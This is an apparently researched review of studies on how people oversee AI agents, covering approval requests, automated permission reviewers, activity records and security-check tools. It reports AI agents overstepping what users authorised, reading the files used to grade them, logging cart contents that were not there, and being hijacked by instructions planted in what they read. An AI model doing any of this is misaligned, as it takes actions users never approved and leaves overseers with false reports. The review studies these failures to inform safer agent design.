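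The researchers combined two methods of prediction. One gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with facts such as their age group and how much they valued privacy. The other found participants who had made similar choices, much as an online shop recommends products. The combined system predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly with no history, 77.7% with a history of one to four questions, and 85.1% with a person's full history, which covered 4 to 16 questions.

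Participants had chosen to share in 69.3% of the test decisions, so a system that always shared would have been slightly more accurate than the model without history. But it would have leaked everything people wanted to keep private, so the kinds of error matter more than the total number of errors. The table below applies the published error rates to 100 requests, 69 of which the person would allow.

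| Per 100 requests | No history | 1–4 questions | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares data the person would withhold | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Withholds data the person would share | 24 | 14 | 10 |

Even with a full history, an assistant that made 20 such decisions a day would share something against its owner's wishes almost daily. Wrongly withholding data would more often be an annoyance, since the owner would notice that the task had failed. The model did worst with payment details, at 59.1% correct, but most of those errors were refusals to share.

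Wu and colleagues could reach 94.4% accuracy by accepting only the system's most confident predictions. But those covered about a quarter of requests, and the person would have to answer the rest.

The test also left out the hardest cases. It used only "always" and "never" answers, although more than half of all answers applied to a single occasion. The people who chose "ask" in Yan's experiment were similarly undecided, and nobody knows how well the system would predict their choices.

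A model that perfectly predicts a user's decisions can still repeat the bad ones. Some of the questions included data that the tool didn't need. When participants wrongly believed that this data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to share unnecessary data too.

### Can a language model make personal decisions?

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States for a short statement of their attitude to privacy instead of a history. One person, for example, wrote that they granted every permission because they wanted the full use of an app. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about permissions for well-known phone apps, such as whether a navigation app could see their contacts.

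Without any personal information, six language models agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests. But many participants can disagree with the majority. GPT-4o, an older model, matched individual decisions only 66.5% of the time, and adding the person's own statement raised this to just 70.4%. The personalized version agreed with all of one person's decisions but only 22% of another's. Some people's statements reduced agreement, in some cases because they contradicted the choices those people then made.

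Low agreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong. The researchers included requests unrelated to the user's task or the app's purpose. Participants refused only 55% of these, whereas the personalized GPT-4o refused about 87%. When people who had disagreed with the model read its explanation, 49% said they now agreed with its decision. This share was 60% when the model had been stricter than they were and 27% when it had been more lenient. But they had just read an argument for the model's side, so Groschupp and colleagues couldn't tell whether its decisions were correct or its explanations were just persuasive.

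The researchers also tried letting the model grant access only when it was completely confident. It then made 64% of the decisions and never granted anything that the participant had refused, but 30% of its decisions denied access that the participant would have allowed. For an agent with many tools, that could leave a lot of work unfinished.

They assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model, for example by hiding an instruction in its description. They also chose famous apps that the models already had information about. A model reviewing the shop's agent would have much less information about the owner's order system, and strangers could send the agent whatever they liked.

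### How programmers answer an agent's requests

The best data on how people respond to approval requests in everyday use cover programmers and were published by a company defending a change to its product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

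Users who approve most of the agent's requests still reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. They do refuse when they have something substantial to judge, so the high approval rate may not just mean that most requests are fine. Many users also avoid the questions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of command-line users have written standing rules that allow certain commands. Many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Yan's participants rarely chose "allow," but they had used their agent for only a few minutes.

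Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because they have already answered so many.

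Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught only six that the model missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total to 943. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage somewhat, because the testers weren't protecting their own files and may have cared less. But the drop over the course of a session is hard to dismiss.

These programmers did far worse than the per-action group in Yan's experiment, who blocked about 60% of overreach despite having no software background. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, each described in plain language, and seven of them were overreach. The programmers had to find one bad command among many good ones. A shop owner's situation would at first resemble that of Yan's participants, but after a few months of approving ordinary refunds it would be much closer to the programmers'.

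Anthropic's review system shows how a developer can make the reviewing model harder to manipulate. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer towards approval. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker's instructions are likely to be there. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions more carefully. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%.

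The model did worse with real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. It missed 17% of 52 such actions, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic says automated review doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

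In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, which brings it to many people who don't program. The published measurements of automated review cover only the coding agent. Overwriting a shared file looks dangerous to any reviewer with technical knowledge, but the owner may be the only one who knows that a $300 refund to a particular customer is a mistake.

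### The case for keeping people in the decision

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that models can't take over these decisions completely. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, mostly through public documentation. Fifteen asked for approval during a run, 16 let users limit where the agent could work, and 14 let users write policies. None used intent anchoring, the paper's term for having a model check each action against the user's request.

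They give five reasons for keeping people involved. First, a user's request is usually too vague to show exactly what the user authorized. Second, some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't work it out. Third, an attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the model guarding it. Fourth, a direct statement such as "read only the files in this folder" is more reliable than a guess about what someone wants. Finally, companies that built their products separately all ended up relying on people.

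The last reason was already getting weaker in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an early preview of automated review, in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf." By August it was the default for many users. Users' own rules still apply first, and the software returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but a model now makes most of the difficult decisions. In any case, a design's popularity shows what companies are willing to sell, and asking the user to approve everything also lets a company blame the user.

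The third reason is a real concern, but test results suggest that it isn't decisive. An attacker can sometimes deceive both the agent and the model reviewing its actions, but this is harder than deceiving the agent alone. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, planted hostile instructions in material that coding agents would read. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with no reviewer and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer. None of the 720 attacks on Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer succeeded, but almost none had succeeded without it, so this result is little evidence of how much the reviewer helped.

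The second reason is the strongest, because better models won't remove it. If the owner promised a customer a refund in person, no model can find that out from the order database. This is a good reason to ask the owner about an unusual refund, but not about every refund.

Wang and colleagues accept much of the objection that people tire of approving actions. They say that constant requests turn users into "OK-button machines," and that a single programming task can produce dozens. They compare these requests to browser warnings about insecure connections, but overstate how often people click through those warnings. They put the figure at more than 90%, while a large study found about 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. To reduce fatigue, they propose letting software handle routine actions and asking people only about risky ones. They cite a research system, RTBAS, that stopped every targeted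 attack in controlled tests with only a 2% loss in usefulness, though no product they examined had adopted it.

That answer seems right, but someone or something still has to decide which actions are risky. The model in Yan's experiment identified all seven cases of overreach and passed them to a person, and people still approved 46% of them. As with alerts, asking people fewer questions helps only if each question comes with the evidence they need to answer it.

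### When the builder isn't there to answer

In all these experiments, the person making the decisions was also the person the agent was meant to serve. That isn't true of many agents that non-expert builders share with other people. If a customer asks the shop's agent for a refund at three in the morning, the owner is asleep and can't approve it. The agent could ask the customer instead, but the customer would approve the refund because they benefit from it.

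The same problem affects an employee who builds an agent for two hundred colleagues and sets it to "ask." If the question goes to whoever is using the agent, someone trying to read a coworker's salary can approve their own request. If it goes to the builder, the builder has to judge requests from two hundred people. Before relying on "ask," a builder needs to make sure the question will go to someone who has the right to approve the request.

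Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 proposals they examined, GuardAgent, dealt with malicious users of a shared agent. They point out that a customer-service agent can't simply do what each user wants, because some users may be trying to misuse it.

Firm rules are therefore more valuable to builders than to the people in Yan's experiment, and may be easier to write. A builder usually knows what the agent is for, while Yan's participants had to plan for an assistant that could do almost anything. The shop owner could allow refunds of up to $20 to the original card, hold larger ones until morning and block the agent from changing prices. Ordinary code can enforce all three rules, and the owner would have only a few larger refunds to check each day.

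Yan suggests ways for software to help people write narrower rules like these. It could show examples of what a rule would cover, or detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a rule for that recipient alone. For actions that people can undo, it could wait a few seconds so the user can cancel. No experiment with builders supports these suggestions yet. A useful experiment would have builders set rules for an agent that other people will use, then send the agent both ordinary and hostile requests while the builders are away.

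## Do activity records and training improve people's judgement?

Most agents keep some record of their actions, so a shop owner who was asleep when an agent issued a refund can look it up in the morning. Several researchers think people could learn what an agent can do by seeing what it did. Others would rather teach people through guided exercises or simulated attacks.

Studies of activity records and training often report better "awareness" or "judgment," which can mean four different things. After reading last night's record, the owner may know which orders the agent opened (knowledge), feel surer of spotting a problem (confidence), promise to be more careful (stated caution), or limit the lookup tool to the sender's own orders (changed configuration). Only the changed configuration protects the next customer, and an owner could make that change without learning much.

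### AgentTrace's five views

Peng and Li designed a prototype called AgentTrace after people they interviewed about OpenClaw asked for a way to see afterwards what an agent had changed. It presents a finished task in five views:

- **Timeline:** the agent's steps in order, with risky ones highlighted.
- **Resources touched:** the files, login keys, websites and other things the agent used.
- **Permission history:** the tool and account behind each major step, and whether the user had approved it.
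- **Source of each action:** what led to it, such as the user's request, a skill or a web page.
- **Lasting changes:** what remains after the task, such as edited files, saved logins or programs still running.

For the shop, the permission history would show that the agent opened an order with the owner's login, and the source view would show that a stranger's email led it to do so. An owner who had never thought about either point could learn both from one incident.

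But an agent's past actions are a poor guide to what it can do. If 1,000 customers each ask about their own order, the resource view will list 1,000 orders, each opened for the customer who placed it. The owner could easily conclude that the agent's access is narrow, even though the same tool would have opened any order for anybody.

### Testing AgentTrace

Peng and Li tested the AgentTrace prototype on 12 people, some technical and some not, who had all used language models before. They reviewed three tasks that an agent had supposedly finished: getting a Python project to run, installing a third-party skill, and automating a service on a local computer. Each task included actions that looked useful but carried some risk, such as leaving a program running in the background. Everyone reviewed the tasks both in AgentTrace and in a chat-style summary with a simplified log, in varying order,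 but nobody configured or ran an agent.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the agent did | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the summary, people's cleanup plans were often as vague as "I would uninstall it." With AgentTrace, they more often named the particular settings, packages and scheduled tasks to check. The study measured understanding, confidence and what people said they would clean up, but not their later choices, because nobody had to set up another agent or change this one's permissions.

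The test also suited AgentTrace, because participants had to say, for example, whether the agent had left lasting changes behind, and AgentTrace has a view that lists them. The researchers prepared the records themselves, so participants never had to deal with gaps or mistakes in them. The researchers counted the risky actions participants found but not the harmless ones they wrongly suspected.

Peng and Li also report that "calibrated trust" rose from 3.3 to 5.2 out of 7, though participants rated this themselves. People with well-calibrated trust would trust an agent that had behaved well more than one that hadn't, but all three tasks contained risky actions.

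Some participants found the source view, which is the most likely to show builders a prompt injection, harder to understand than the other views.

### More confidence without more accuracy

A second set of experiments is less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used or checked the agent but didn't configure it.

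In the last study, each person saw eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. For four answers, they had the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots. For the other four, they had an improved version that also listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence.

People judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the improved one, or 35 and 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either record, and that the small gain came from people no longer rejecting two good answers.

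The improved record cut the average time taken by people who caught an error from 271 seconds to 230. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the improved record, averaging 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary one. There were only 11 such cases with each version, so the true difference in confidence could be much smaller.

An earlier study in the series suggests one reason. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart summarized the agent's steps and 65% when a checklist compared the result with the requirements, although the tasks differed.

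AgentTrace probably did better than Magentic-UI because its participants had an easier question. They had to say what the agent had done, which was in the record. Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether the result was right, which could depend on a source the agent had never looked at. The shop owner often faces this harder question. For example, a record can show that the agent refunded $300 but not whether the customer deserved the refund.

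In both experiments, people also read the record because the researchers asked them to. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners and found that 57.9% wanted audit logs or some other lasting record, but people who want a record may not read it every week. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking rather than full review.

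### Who writes the record

In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The improved record had the same weakness, because when the agent's own account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the researchers marked it as met too.

*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a way around this problem. Its software runs the agent in an isolated environment and records from outside every program's requests to the operating system and the network. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used for grading. A person who checked only the results would have missed both. The experiments didn't test whether people could understand these records.

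The shop owner already has two records kept outside the agent, one by the order system and one by the email service. Both would survive if a hijacked agent deleted its own messages. But if the agent and the owner share a login, the order system's record won't show which of them made each lookup.

### A guided security check

Aegis4All, a skill described in June 2026, helps non-technical people find and fix unsafe settings in OpenClaw with three typed commands.

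"Safe check" runs about 20 checks, such as whether the agent has administrator rights, whether login keys are stored as plain text, and whether strangers can send the agent messages. The skill then scores the setup out of 100, deducting more points for more serious failures. "Show guide" explains how to fix each problem, and the agent can make some of the changes itself. If the owner agrees, "Inject rules" adds 146 lines of safety rules to the agent's instruction files, though the model can still disregard them.

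Aegis4All leaves some important fixes to the owner. It doesn't move the agent to a computer account with fewer rights, because that would shut the agent down partway through. When the developers tried the skill on a Windows computer, the score rose from 62.5 to 76.5, but the agent still had administrator rights.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports a trial with 10 volunteers from fields outside computing, none of whom had programmed or managed computer systems professionally. They changed an agent's settings themselves, which makes them closer to non-expert builders than most agent studies' participants, but they weren't building an agent for other people.

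All 10 people ran the scan. Six made all the required fixes and four made some of them. Everyone's score improved, and the average rose from 67.75 to 83.30. One person gained 44 points, while the other nine gained about 12 on average.

Participants also rated their own security knowledge and attitudes before and after, and the average rose from 3.29 to 3.61 out of 5. Their confidence that they could check a system rose from 2.90 to 3.60, while their self-rated risk awareness fell from 3.80 to 3.60. These ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge, because nobody tested whether participants were right.

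The developers attribute the fall to people discovering gaps in their knowledge, which is plausible. But they treat higher ratings as learning and some of the lower ones as more realistic self-assessment, so almost any result would have counted in the tool's favor.

### What ten people can show

The trial shows that people without technical training can make an agent's settings safer if something guides them through the job. It can't show how many would fail, because even with no failures among 10 people, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%.

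The trial had no control group, so it also can't show that Aegis4All works better than a printed checklist, or than OpenClaw's own security audit, which the skill runs as part of its scan. The same scan was used to tell people what to fix and to score their fixes, so an independent check of the settings or an attempted attack would have been a fairer test.

The clearest finding is that six of the seven people who said they basically understood the repair guides completed every fix, while none of the three who found the guides confusing did. Participants gave these opinions after the task, so some may have called the guides confusing because they had failed. Still, better guides look like an easier improvement than more lessons about risk.

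The trial ended after the second scan. Nobody checked whether the settings were still in place a month later, or whether these people would set up their next agent more safely without help.

### Does experience teach caution?

People may not need training if using an agent teaches them to be careful. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with an OpenClaw agent that the researchers had configured. The students had used chatbots but had little experience with agents.

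In the second task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of 5 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation. The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent hadn't exactly disobeyed, and one student acknowledged having told it to send.

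The unwanted email didn't make the students more cautious in the next task, comparing internship offers. Their wish for approval dropped to 2.50, slightly below its level in the first task. The drop makes sense, because a student can ignore a bad recommendation but can't take back an email. It also suggests that they learned a lesson about sending email rather than about the agent, which still had access to the email account.

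The study has limits as evidence about learning. All 20 students did the tasks in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of experience from the differences between tasks. Fifteen of them were worried about security and unintended actions before they started. The students also only stated what they would want, and never had to choose permissions for an agent.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, looked at longer experience by surveying 162 vibe coders, who leave most of the programming to an AI tool. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. The non-developers are builders without much technical training, but the survey was about code rather than agents and had no questions specifically about security.

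All three groups had similar views of the code's flaws but responded to them differently. When something broke, non-developers were more likely than professionals to say they asked the same tool to try again instead of finding the fault themselves. They were also more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

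Asking the tool again can be a sensible way to fix a visible error, especially as the tools improve, but it doesn't help with errors the builder can't see. For example, an application that shows one customer's orders to another may run without any obvious fault, so the builder has no reason to ask for a repair.

Fawzy and colleagues then tried to separate the kinds of experience. People who had been vibe coding for longer re-prompted less, but they didn't check the code more often. Those who spent more time coding without AI re-prompted less and also checked the code more often. So vibe coding practice alone may not teach people to check the code. These are self-reports from a single survey, though, and careful people may be more inclined to write code themselves.

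Simulated attacks could give people experience without real victims. Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator" and say that finding a threat changes behavior, but their evidence is that HAT-Lab participants said they would be more cautious. Research on other security training also often relies on self-reports instead of observed behavior. *TrainShield* (2026) tested a browser extension that gave people short lessons when something risky happened, and evaluated it after two weeks by asking them how aware they felt.

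### Which study measured which outcome

| Study | Participants | Knowledge | Confidence | Stated caution | Changed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace | 12 people with mixed technical skills | Yes | Yes | Clean-up plans only | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 technology company employees | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aegis4All | 10 non-technical people | Self-ratings only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
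| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 computer science students | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fawzy and colleagues | 162 vibe coders | Self-ratings only | No | Reported habits only | No |

One of these outcomes can improve without another. The improved Magentic-UI record raised people's confidence but didn't help them catch more errors. Aegis4All's users made their agents safer but rated their own awareness of risk slightly lower. If a platform measured only how informed its builders felt, the first result would look like a success and the second might look like a failure.

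### When the record comes too late

Reading an activity record can't undo a disclosure. Once the shop's agent has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, the owner can warn the customer but can't get the address back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of ways that people and agents fail each other, includes cases, such as the students' email, where control returns to the user only after the important actions are complete. Pochampally and colleagues recommend an activity log, but they also want the agent to show a preview before any irreversible action.

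A record of an agent's actions can lead the builder to narrow the agent's access before the next run. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. A list of the altered files would have shown where to set the limit.

Some evidence from phones suggests that people act on such information. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) gave Android users a tool for controlling what their apps could access, then told them how often apps had used their data. One message reported that 10 apps had shared the person's location 5,398 times in 14 days. In response, 58% of participants changed their settings. The study had only 23 participants, according to the university's own account, *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy* (Spice, 2015). They were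 also protecting themselves, while the shop owner would be protecting customers. No comparable study seems to have examined whether builders change an agent's permissions after seeing a record of its activity.

The phone messages worked during ordinary use, before anything had gone wrong. An agent's record could do the same if it compared the access the agent used with the access it had. An entry such as "Opened one order per email; able to open all 60,000" would give the shop owner a reason to restrict the lookup tool after one night without incident. The first night would still be a risk, so access that could do serious damage in one run needs a limit before the agent starts.
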